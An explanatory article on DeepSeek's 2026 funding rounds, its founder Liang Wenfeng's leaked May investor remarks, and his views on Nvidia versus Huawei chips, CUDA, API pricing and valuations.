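# DeepSeek's July 2026 funding pause and the leaked remarks of its founder, Liang Wenfeng

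## DeepSeek, its founder and the chips it depends on

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, best known for language models that anyone may download and that cost little to run. In late July 2026 it told some prospective investors that it was suspending a sale of shares, its second to outsiders. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that these investors had expected to sign within days and heard the news by word of mouth. Earlier that week, a transcript had spread across the Chinese internet, purporting to record what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an earlier group of investors in May about the company's reliance on chips from the American firm Nvidia and China's lag behind the United States in AI. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and DeepSeek had not confirmed it, but people close to the talks attributed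 the pause partly to Liang's frustration at the coverage. DeepSeek resumed the sale in August and closed it in October at about 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion), twice what it had sought in August. The deal valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), and no Chinese AI firm had ever raised more venture money.

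### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang grew up in Guangdong province, the son of two primary-school teachers. He entered Zhejiang University at 17 and left in 2010 with a master's degree in information and communication engineering. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) describes his move into finance. He wrote stock-trading algorithms, opened a small investment firm in 2013, and two years later founded High-Flyer with college friends. High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, which uses software rather than a human manager to choose its trades. By the end of 2021 it managed more than $13.79 billion. It then suffered heavy losses, apologized publicly to clients and faced a regulatory squeeze on quantitative funds. By January 2025 it managed a reported $8 billion. It was still very profitable for its owners, and its funds returned about 57% in 2025.

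The chips came from the trading business, High-Flyer, which bought far more than its trading needed. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu's (2023) interview for the Chinese outlet Waves, Liang said the firm started with a single card (the Chinese industry's everyday word for an AI processor) and had 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. High-Flyer's first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 processors. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for quantitative investing alone. He attributed the rest to curiosity, and compared the purchase to buying a piano for a household that can afford one and has people keen to play it.

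Others found this odd. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes a business partner who told the Financial Times, "We didn't take him seriously." But Liang began buying his thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, before Washington started to limit their sale to China, so he already had them when ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Yu cites a 2023 estimate that no more than five companies in China owned over 10,000 such processors. Apart from Liang's, these were mostly giants on the scale of the search company Baidu.

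In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human intelligence in all areas. It named the new venture DeepSeek in May and set it up as a separate company that summer. High-Flyer supplied money, computers and some of the first staff.

### Why Liang did without outside money

Liang later turned investors away, but in 2023 the reluctance was mutual. He told Yu that he had been talking to possible funders and had found the venture capitalists uneasy. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies to sell at a profit some years later, so they want products soon, and DeepSeek meant to put research first. Liang acknowledged that basic research earns a very low return on investment.

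Original research also costs more than imitation. A lab that copies a published design can train its model in a few tries, but finding something new requires running and comparing many experiments, each of which uses compute, the processing power available to train and run models. High-Flyer had a research budget for this, and Liang said it could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it was giving to charity each year if DeepSeek needed the money.

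In a second Waves interview a year later, in July 2024, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Once DeepSeek's chatbot had millions of users, the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba both tried to invest. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Liang also hesitated to take any money that might change his practice of giving the models away.

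The point about chips probably mattered most, since more money could not buy processors that Nvidia was not permitted to ship. But it holds only as long as Liang can cover DeepSeek's other costs. According to The Information (2026), DeepSeek relied entirely on his personal wealth until the spring of 2026, when it opened its first round to outside investors and Tencent took a stake.

Liang said little of this in public. By the start of 2025 he had given only those two interviews, both to Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, and had otherwise stayed mostly out of public view. A long record of him talking freely to investors was therefore rare, if it was genuine.

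### The model that shook Nvidia

DeepSeek was short of chips, so it worked on ways to need fewer of them. Its V2 model of May 2024 used a new method of keeping track of the text it had already read, which took only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. V2 also used a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes any given word. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan for each million tokens (word fragments) the model handled, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and its larger Chinese rivals cut their prices in response. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price.

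DeepSeek released two more models at the turn of the year, V3 and then R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they had trained V3 for less than $6 million on Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version made for the Chinese market. The company said R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's comparable model, o1. DeepSeek also released a free app, which by 27 January 2025 had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

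Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day, which took $593 billion off its market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and more than twice the previous record, which was also Nvidia's (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). An index of chip stocks fell 9.2%. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying costly chips in ever larger numbers, but DeepSeek had made a good model that seemed to have needed few of them. One economist told Reuters that this could mean less demand for chips, power stations and large data centres.

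This reasoning had several flaws. The $6 million covered only V3's training run, the single large computation that produces a model. It left out the earlier research and experiments, which Liang had said are what make research expensive. A cheaper model also doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips, because people may use it more. A fund manager whose firm held almost a million Nvidia shares called the sell-off an overreaction at the time, arguing that DeepSeek was competing with ChatGPT, not with data-centre suppliers. Others doubted the story itself. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, alleged that DeepSeek had newer Nvidia chips than US rules allowed, a suspicion that US officials later pursued too.

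The market recovered, and Nvidia reached a record value in October 2026. A separate rout in AI stocks then cut that value by nearly $1.4 trillion, according to Puri (2026) in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. DeepSeek's reputation outlasted the panic. Many people had come to see the company as proof that China could compete in AI without the best American hardware, so it was news that its founder had apparently told investors how much he relied on Nvidia.

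### AI processors, CUDA, Ascend and the export controls

A language model is a long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce a word, a computer multiplies and adds its way through a large share of the list. To train the model, it does this for trillions of words and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the next guess. The calculations are simple and most don't depend on one another, so they suit graphics processors, which Nvidia first built to draw video games and which can do thousands of calculations at once. An ordinary computer processor does far fewer at a time.

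Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for data. Besides calculation speed, buyers therefore care about how fast a chip reads its memory, how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and how often something in the cluster breaks down. Nvidia sells the chips, the links between them and the software as one system. Running a finished model for customers is less demanding because a small group of chips can answer each request, so a lab can usually move this work to another maker's hardware sooner than it can move training.

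The software is CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in the 2000s. It consists of a programming language for Nvidia's chips and a large set of ready-made routines for the operations that AI programs use most. Most researchers never write CUDA directly, but use higher-level tools that rely on it. To move code that depends on CUDA to another company's chip, engineers have to find or write substitutes for the routines, check that the results still agree, and then recover the lost speed. DeepSeek saves money by tuning its code closely to the hardware, so it would have more of this work to redo than most labs.

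Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, makes the main Chinese alternative, a line of AI processors called Ascend. The current model is the Ascend 950. The chips come with Huawei's own counterpart to CUDA, but fewer programmers have used it, and for fewer years, so there is less existing code to reuse and less advice available when something fails. Huawei also has trouble manufacturing the chips, because US restrictions keep it out of the most advanced foreign chip factories and keep much of the best chipmaking equipment out of Chinese ones.

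In the 2024 interview, Liang argued that Nvidia's lead was the work of a whole Western technical community that could see the next generation of technology coming and had a roadmap for it. Many Chinese chip projects struggled, he said, because they had no such community and got their information second-hand. He said that graphics cards hold no secrets in theory, but that it takes time to build a team from nothing and catch up with technology that keeps advancing. He also guessed that Chinese labs, which have poorer access to chips, needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data.

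The US introduced the export controls in October 2022. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, they cut Chinese AI companies off from leading chips such as Nvidia's H100 when DeepSeek's parent had its 10,000 A100s but would need more to keep up with OpenAI and Meta. Suppliers need a licence from the US government, which may refuse, to provide Chinese companies with chips above a certain level of performance. Nvidia responded to the first version of the rules with the H800, which had slower links between chips to keep it under the limit. Washington tightened the rules a year later to cover it. The limit has changed several times since, and recent processors such as the B200 and GB300 exceed it. Chinese companies may keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect, which is why Liang's early purchases were so valuable.

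It is less clear how many chips DeepSeek has. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that the company had access to more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged having the 10,000 A100s.

### How a private funding round works

A private company raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors it chooses. The price is described by the pre-money valuation, which is what both sides agree the company is worth before the investment, and the post-money valuation, which is that figure plus the new money.

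Suppose a founder owns all 800 shares of a small firm, and investors accept a pre-money valuation of 80 million yuan, or 100,000 yuan a share. They put in 20 million yuan and receive 200 new shares. The firm's post-money valuation is 100 million yuan, and the investors own 200 of its 1,000 shares, or 20%. The founder has sold nothing and still has shares worth 80 million yuan, but the founder's stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution. A higher valuation reduces dilution. At a pre-money valuation of 180 million yuan, the same 20 million would have bought only 10% of the firm.

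DeepSeek's second round worked the same way, but with larger sums. The new investors hold their shares through a single partnership, which received 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global. The registration records do not include the price. Press reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan and, if that is right, the pre-money valuation was about 510 billion yuan. A 10% stake in DeepSeek before the round would have shrunk to about 8.3% after it.

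Getting to that point takes weeks or months. The company, or a bank acting for it, tells potential investors roughly how much it wants to raise and at what price. Interested investors say how much they would like to put in, though they can still withdraw without penalty. They then study the company's accounts, contracts and legal position while the two sides settle the terms. If investors want more shares than are on offer, the company decides how many each one gets. The parties are committed only when they sign the investment agreements. The investors then pay, and in China the company enters its new shareholders in a public register, which is where Yicai Global got its list.

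The investors who learned of the funding pause in July 2026 had reached the last step before signing. They had presumably done most of the work by then, but according to Fan and Li, they had no signed investment agreement to hold DeepSeek to.

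## The first outside funding round, April to June 2026

DeepSeek's first round opened in April 2026 and closed in mid-June, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). On 20 May, during the round, Liang held the investor meeting whose transcript later spread online. To raise the money, he dropped a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", as translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026).

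### Why Liang changed his mind

DeepSeek first planned a small round. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the company wanted to raise at least $300 million, which it could spend on computing and on pay for top researchers, at a valuation of at least $10 billion. At those figures, DeepSeek would have sold about 3% of itself. Liang probably did not need the cash, because two months later he put about ten times as much into the company himself.

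Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* that the round was meant to price DeepSeek's staff options and keep core employees. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so its value depends on what the shares are worth. Because no outsider had ever bought DeepSeek's shares, its researchers could only guess their value, while a rival could offer them cash or shares with a market price. Even a small sale to outsiders would give them a price to go by.

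Richer companies were already hiring DeepSeek's people. According to *DeepSeek Before V4*, Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, in late 2025. Guo Daya, a core author of R1, left a few months later, as did a lead researcher on DeepSeek's text-recognition models. More people stayed than left, but Liang seems to have taken the losses seriously. In the transcript he calls the team's stability DeepSeek's one core interest and its biggest risk, and says the funding round had largely dealt with that risk because staff now held valuable options.

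The Information later reported another motive, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking. They said his change of heart was prompted by Anthropic's April release of a preview of Mythos, a model the company described as powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Liang concluded that DeepSeek would need far more money for data and compute to match such a model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026).

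Mythos is a good explanation for why the sale grew from $300 million to $7.4 billion, but a weaker one for the original plan. Raising $300 million would not have taken DeepSeek far towards catching Anthropic, but it was plenty to set a price for employees' stock options. The round most likely began as a way to keep staff and grew into a way to pay for compute, though this order is partly a guess because the reports don't date Liang's decision.

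The larger sum also marks a change from 2024, when Liang said money had never been the problem. In the transcript, he blames DeepSeek's lack of compute on the difficulty of buying chips in China and the smaller sums that Chinese companies invest. Semafor compared the round with the $65 billion Anthropic had recently raised and OpenAI's $122 billion, which are about nine and sixteen times as much. DeepSeek could not turn to the same backers because the US government had barred American investors from funding Chinese AI companies since January 2025, as Fortune (2026) noted. An analyst cited by Semafor thought it pointless for DeepSeek to match its rivals' computing budgets while it had so little access to American hardware.

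### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

Fortune reported that DeepSeek's valuation rose from $10 billion in mid-April to $20 billion within three weeks, and had climbed again by 6 May. *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, in the newsletter crossingriver, put the expected post-money valuation at $45 billion to $50 billion about three weeks after the first figure. DeepSeek's release of a preview of its V4 model in April may have helped, but it does not explain the whole increase. The initial $10 billion was a minimum for a small sale, and was far below what investors would pay.

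They would also have bought many more shares. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, an article from the business magazine Caijing, quotes an investor involved in the deal who said that backers had expressed interest in investing more than 100 billion yuan. DeepSeek took 50 billion. The larger figure is one person's estimate. Expressions of interest are not binding, and investors who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to request more than they want.

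On the other hand, the comparison with 50 billion may understate the competition. Liang bought about 20 billion yuan of the shares himself, which left about 31 billion for outsiders. If the 100 billion came from outsiders alone, they sought more than three times what they got. DeepSeek could therefore choose its shareholders and set unusual terms.

### The investors and their terms

TMTPost's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* has the fullest list of contributions. The amounts, which come from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal, add up to about 51 billion yuan.

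| Investor | Business | Billion yuan | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 | 39% |
| Tencent | Internet services and games | 10 | 20% |
| CATL and its affiliate Puquan Capital | Batteries; investment | 5 | 10% |
| NetEase | Games and internet services | 3 | 6% |
| JD.com | Online retail | 3 | 6% |
| Monolith | Venture capital | 3 | 6% |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital | 3 | 6% |
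| Loyal Valley Capital | Investment | 1.5 | 3% |
| Shixiang | Technology investment | 1.5 | 3% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | State investment fund | 0.98 | 2% |

Alibaba, which had tried to invest in DeepSeek earlier, is not on the list. The state's role was much smaller than people had expected. In May, Fortune wrote that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, and there was speculation that the Big Fund, a state chip-industry fund, would lead the round. When the round closed, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest backer instead.

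Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, the largest share of the raise but well under half. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, calls this a controlling share of the raise, but Liang's control of DeepSeek doesn't depend on it. He already owned nearly all of the company, and the terms kept the new investors from voting.

The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors put their money into a limited partnership, which Liang managed and which held the DeepSeek shares for them. The manager of such a partnership makes its decisions, so the investors have a financial interest in DeepSeek but no votes. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell. If it runs from the round's close, it ends in mid-2031, well after the Shanghai listing that DeepSeek was considering for 2027.

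Only the state AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Its stake of roughly a quarter of one percent was too small to outvote anyone, but as a direct shareholder it has a formal place in the company that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, lacks.

According to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026), Liang also told investors at the May meeting that they must not recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start competing companies. This was an odd request to make of venture capital firms, whose business is backing people who leave to start companies, but it fits his worry about the team. Tencent, the largest outside investor, had hired Wang Bingxuan only months before.

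### The published valuations

Press reports give several valuations for the round, from about 351 billion yuan to 400 billion. Most of the difference comes from whether they include the 51 billion yuan of new money. Jiang gives a value of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment, and TMTPost gives one just short of 400 billion. Subtracting the new money leaves about 350 billion.

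That matches the lower figures. The research firm Sacra lists $51.82 billion, or about 351 billion yuan, without stating whether it is pre-money or post-money. Dina, citing Reuters, gives a range of $52 billion to $59 billion. The ends of that range differ by about $7 billion, roughly the size of the round, so they are probably the pre-money and post-money valuations. Wallstreetcn's figure of more than 350 billion yuan must also be pre-money, because the article calculates a 43% rise from it to the 500 billion yuan pre-money valuation that DeepSeek sought in August.

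The best-supported valuations are about 350 billion yuan pre-money and 400 billion post-money. The article that Sinocism translated gives 367.5 billion yuan as the pre-money valuation. Adding the full 51 billion would make the post-money valuation 418.5 billion, higher than in the other reports. Adding only the outsiders' 31 billion gives 398.5 billion, so the 367.5 billion may already include Liang's contribution, though this could be a coincidence.

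The distinction matters when calculating the first investors' gains. They bought into a company worth 400 billion yuan including their money, so a pre-money valuation of 500 billion in August meant a paper gain of 25% for them, not 43%. Liang also gave up little of DeepSeek. The new shares came to nearly 13% of the company, but he bought two-fifths of them, leaving outsiders with less than 8%.

*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) calls DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup at this price. That is true only among private companies, because Zhipu, a rival already listed in Hong Kong, had a market value of $95 billion at the time, according to Jiang.

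### Research before profit

Liang's remarks to these investors matter more than usual because they have no votes with which to hold him to his word. Some of his remarks were public before the leak. In June, Jiang quoted a source who said Liang had repeatedly stressed the pursuit of AGI at the meeting and had told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. The transcript, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, matches this account and gives his reasoning at length.

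Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below. Language models came first, then reasoning models like R1, and then agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. He expects the next step to be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after its makers finish training it. He gives the example of a new employee who, after two months of getting to know a company, understands an instruction to fetch Xiao Wang. A model must first be told who Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Once models can learn as the employee does, Liang thinks, they will be able to help build their successors, and robots can come after that.

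He admitted that DeepSeek did not know how to do this. According to The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works that translated much of the question-and-answer session, he told investors that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. He thought the search needed many people thinking about the problem but very few chips, and he compared it to a lucky dip that anyone may try.

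The plan leaves out a lot that investors might have liked. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang ruled out work on world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, as irrelevant to greater intelligence at this stage. He admitted that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products and had deliberately left many products unimproved. In the transcript he compares today's consumer market to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon. DeepSeek will take consumer business within easy reach but won't interrupt its work on AGI for it. When an investor asked about products for finance, law and medicine, he said they would come after a general agent, starting with one that writes software. Even with software, DeepSeek first tests whether a new model helps its own researchers build the next one.

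One investor asked whether DeepSeek should model itself on Bell Labs, the AT&T research laboratory where the transistor was invented. Liang rejected the comparison because Bell Labs had not needed to sell anything. He said DeepSeek was a company that had to survive, and the government would not give him a cent. The state AI fund did buy about 1 billion yuan of shares, but as an investment rather than a subsidy. ChinaTalk reads the remark as assuring investors that DeepSeek would be careful with money.

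### Open models and the ten-month rule

Liang also told investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models, probably including the strongest. This could limit its revenue, because its licence lets anyone run the models for free, and DeepSeek earns nothing when a company installs one on its own computers. DeepSeek charges customers by the token to use its API, which lets their software send requests to models on DeepSeek's machines, but other companies can offer the same service with the same models.

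He answers that they can't do it as cheaply. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that the equipment pays for itself in about ten months. At that rate, a server that costs 1 million yuan would have to bring in about 100,000 yuan a month. Over five years, it would bring in 6 million yuan, six times its cost. Liang calls this a sixfold profit, though strictly the profit is five times the cost, before electricity and staff. If the server lasts only three years, it would bring in 3.6 million yuan. Both totals assume that the server stays busy and that prices hold, and Liang expected the multiple to fall to four or three.

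Liang considered this a reasonable profit. When someone at the meeting objected in a written comment that it was too high, he agreed that there was room to cut prices but argued that doing so would bring in few new customers because everyone could already afford the service. He also said that if DeepSeek doubled its prices, customers would use almost as much and revenue would nearly double, so the company was choosing to earn less than it could. He recalled that employees cheered in the company chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three-quarters.

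Liang also had a commercial reason for the restraint. He believed that running the same models cost companies such as Alibaba and Tencent several times as much as it cost DeepSeek. If DeepSeek charged six times its cost, a competitor whose costs were six times higher would make no profit at that price, but if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its cost, the competitor could charge twenty times DeepSeek's cost and take its customers. Liang applied the same logic to the whole industry, arguing that a company that wants 5% of the world's economic output from AI will lose to one that is content with 1%, and that this will continue until somebody asks for too little to stay in business.

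The argument depends on DeepSeek keeping a large cost advantage, and Liang gave investors only his own estimate of it. He also promised to help other companies, even competitors, run DeepSeek's models well. That would shrink the advantage if they accepted, but he thought most would find the work too hard to organize.

An earlier calculation supports the size of the margin. ChinaTalk points to a February 2025 analysis in which DeepSeek put R1's revenue at $562,027 on an average day and its profit at 545% of cost. That makes revenue almost six and a half times cost, close to Liang's multiple. The revenue figure was what DeepSeek would have earned if it had charged R1's full price for every token, including those in its free app. The calculation therefore shows how cheaply DeepSeek could run the model, but its actual revenue was much lower. At $562,027 a day, it would have taken in $205 million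 in a year, while Sacra puts its 2025 revenue at about $7 million.

### Selling access as the fallback

When an investor asked how he would balance pure research against the demands of the stock market, Liang replied that DeepSeek could do both. In The Low Down's translation, he thought DeepSeek could bring in a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026 and, with further growth, would not be far from a net profit. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek would focus entirely on selling access to its existing models, and that business could support a listed company. Elsewhere in the transcript, he suggested that API revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research.

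The forecast was ambitious in May but looks reasonable now. DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and was still making a loss, according to The Information. Most of the growth came at the end of that period, and by July its annualized revenue (the monthly figure multiplied by twelve) was between $400 million and $500 million. Sacra estimates it at $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. If September's pace held through December, DeepSeek's 2026 revenue would be about $450 million.

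Part of the jump came from higher prices, which Sacra says DeepSeek introduced in late summer. This supports Liang's view that customers would keep buying if he charged more. It fits less well with his account of a company that preferred to charge less, unless its equipment had also become more expensive. In that case, the ten-month rule would require a price increase.

Even so, the fallback business could not justify the price investors paid. The post-money valuation of $59 billion was about 130 times DeepSeek's annualized revenue in July, and would still be 59 times the September figure. One dealmaker told Caijing that pricing an AI model company is like pricing an option and has little to do with cash flow. The first-round investors paid mostly for the chance that Liang's research would succeed, and they agreed to wait five years without a vote.

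## What Liang said about Nvidia and Huawei chips

Liang told the investors in May that he wanted to use their money to buy as many Nvidia processors as he could find at a tolerable price. At the same meeting, he predicted that Huawei's chips would soon be able to replace them. He still wanted Nvidia's because he wanted compute in 2026 and thought Huawei would take years to make enough chips.

The fullest Chinese text of Liang's remarks, a PDF that circulated in July, looks like the output of speech-recognition software. In one sentence, Nvidia cards have a "ten-month social cost". Liang almost certainly said that they earn back their cost in ten months, which sounds similar in Chinese. Translators added more errors, and one English version turned 50 billion yuan into 500 billion. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) translates a shorter version,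 in which Tencent's technology news site arranged Liang's remarks into 118 items. That version includes most of the same hardware claims but omits several of his qualifications.

### Turning the money into cards

When asked how many cards DeepSeek needed, Liang said more was always better. He said he would spend all the money on cards without hesitation if he could, and would pay somewhat extra to do so. Ideally, he said, he would spend it all within six months.

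Liang compared buying cards with leaving the money in a bank at about 2% interest. A bank would pay 20,000 yuan in a year on 1 million yuan. The same sum spent on cards would bring in 1.2 million yuan in a year under DeepSeek's ten-month pricing rule, though the cards would use electricity and lose value.

The bank comparison works only for cards that serve paying customers. Liang said later in the meeting that businesses' limited demand for the current generation of AI, rather than compute, would eventually limit DeepSeek's revenue from it. Any further cards would go to research, which has no customers, so an investor who accepted the comparison for all 50 billion yuan would have been too optimistic.

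Liang did not expect DeepSeek to spend all the money from its first round in 2026. He said cards were hard to find and expensive, and that the purchasing department would have done extremely well if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that year. Wu's translation agrees with the Chinese text here. Spending 20 billion yuan, his best case, would have left 60% of the round unspent at the end of the year.

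Liang expected most of the chips DeepSeek did buy to come from Nvidia. The company had about 20,000 H100-equivalents in May, most of them a month or two old, and he said that large deliveries over the next few months would be basically all Nvidia. This differs from DeepSeek's public image as Huawei's partner. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend chips and that the company gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so Huawei could tune its hardware for it. DeepSeek could do both and still buy mostly from Nvidia.

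An investor asked whether clusters built now might be out of date within three years. Liang replied that a company could write off Nvidia cards over five years but should write off Huawei's within three, because they would use too much electricity after that. He said any number of B200s would be worth buying, including for Tencent or Alibaba if they could get them at a reasonable price. The end of his answer is garbled, but he seems to have doubted that they could.

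### The "noncompliant" cards

Liang made his most sensitive remark about hardware while answering a question in the meeting's chat about whether Chinese chips could catch up in time for AGI. He said Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, a figure he thought he could state publicly. The big internet companies were getting about ten times as many and needed Huawei's chips more, he said, because DeepSeek could buy some cards that were *bu hegui*, or noncompliant. He said DeepSeek was therefore buying from Huawei mainly to help Huawei improve the software and tools around its chips.

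In ChinaTalk's independent translation, which matches the Chinese, Liang says that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Wu's translation omits both this remark and the figure of 16,000 from its chapters on compute and domestic chips. The summary in Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* also omits the remark, as does Tencent's news site. The site had an obvious reason for caution, since Tencent is DeepSeek's largest outside investor and, ChinaTalk thinks, probably one of the internet companies Liang had in mind. But it was also cutting a four-hour meeting down to 118 items, and may have dropped the remark for brevity.

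Liang does not name the rule that these cards would break. The US export controls are the obvious candidate, because he had just said he would take any B200s he could get, and B200s exceed the American limit. But the Chinese word means only "not in compliance" and could also refer to a breach of Chinese rules. He also does not say which model the cards are, how many there are, who would sell them or in which country they would run. He says that DeepSeek *can* buy them, but does not quite admit that it had done so.

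The transcript does not show that the coming Nvidia deliveries Liang mentioned were a large batch of smuggled chips. Nvidia is allowed to sell China chips that fall below the American limit or that Washington licenses, and Liang does not tell the investors which models he has ordered. Still, he gives noncompliant cards as a reason for needing Huawei less, and a handful of them would probably not have reduced that need.

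He also does not explain why DeepSeek could buy such cards when larger companies could not. Tencent and Alibaba may have more to lose from American penalties because they have foreign shareholders and overseas business, but this is a guess. The host had already asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details, particularly the number of cards.

### Why Liang thinks CUDA is losing its hold

According to ChinaTalk, training on Chinese chips drew more questions than any other subject at the meeting. Liang was more confident about it than his purchasing plans might suggest. He said that the protection CUDA gave Nvidia was collapsing quickly, and that within a year people would see that software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem and that the only remaining one was how many chips the factories could make.

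Part of Liang's argument is that AI can now write code. Reproducing CUDA's ready-made routines is a good task for it because an engineer can check each new routine's results against those of the old one.

He also considers TileLang important. DeepSeek uses this programming language to write such routines. Suppose a model has to multiply two very large tables of numbers. The chip can't hold both tables in its fastest memory, so the program cuts them into small tiles, fetches a few at a time, multiplies them and stores the result. An engineer using CUDA has to arrange much of this specifically for Nvidia's hardware. In TileLang, the engineer describes the tiles and the calculation, and a compiler (a program that translates code into a chip's own instructions) handles most of the rest. If someone builds a good compiler for Huawei's chips, the same code can run on them with much less rewriting.

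Liang said that DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's cards while hardly using Nvidia's software, and that it only had to do the same on Huawei's cards. An investor worried that this would make the models slower, since he understood that DeepSeek had previously relied on PTX, a low-level Nvidia language that gives programmers close control of the chip. Liang replied that engineers could write code far faster in TileLang than in CUDA, and that he could accept the 1% to 2% loss of speed. He added that people still wrote all of DeepSeek's TileLang code, but that the company had a project to let AI do it.

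CUDA has to work on Nvidia's gaming cards as well as its AI processors, which made sense when games were the bigger market. Now that AI is bigger, Liang expects both Nvidia and Huawei to design chips for AI alone. Much of the old software would then matter less, even to Nvidia.

There is good evidence that the software problem was real. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, to be years behind. Investors also can't infer much about the loss on Huawei's hardware from a loss of 1% to 2% on Nvidia's mature hardware, and Liang acknowledged that the work of replacing Nvidia's routines was unfinished.

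More recent experience supports his view. In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on more than 50,000 Chinese processors. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked the account against the model's size and the chips' likely speed and found it feasible. Meituan said it never had to restart training from an earlier saved version. It did not publish how much of the time the chips were doing useful work, so the case shows that Chinese hardware can finish a large training run, but not that it can do so efficiently.

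Epoch AI also describes a way for Huawei to catch up. Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to push Huawei's hard, which exposes faults that Huawei then fixes. Liang made nearly the same argument. He said Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, where he could buy Nvidia's cards, but the shortage had forced everyone to make the Chinese chips work. He concluded that Nvidia was digging its own grave. That is unfair to Nvidia, since by his own account the cause was that Chinese companies could not buy its chips, which Washington had restricted.

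DeepSeek would rather not make chips. Liang said a company running a power station doesn't need to build its own generators if it can buy them at a reasonable price. DeepSeek builds its own clusters and intends to build larger ones, but whether it ever designs a processor will depend on how much it would gain.

### Four Ascend 950s for one GB300

Liang said Huawei's supernode, a very large computer that joins thousands of Ascend 950s with fast connections, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. He said it could do every task they could and respond just as quickly, but that it took four Huawei cards to match one of Nvidia's and that Huawei was two years behind.

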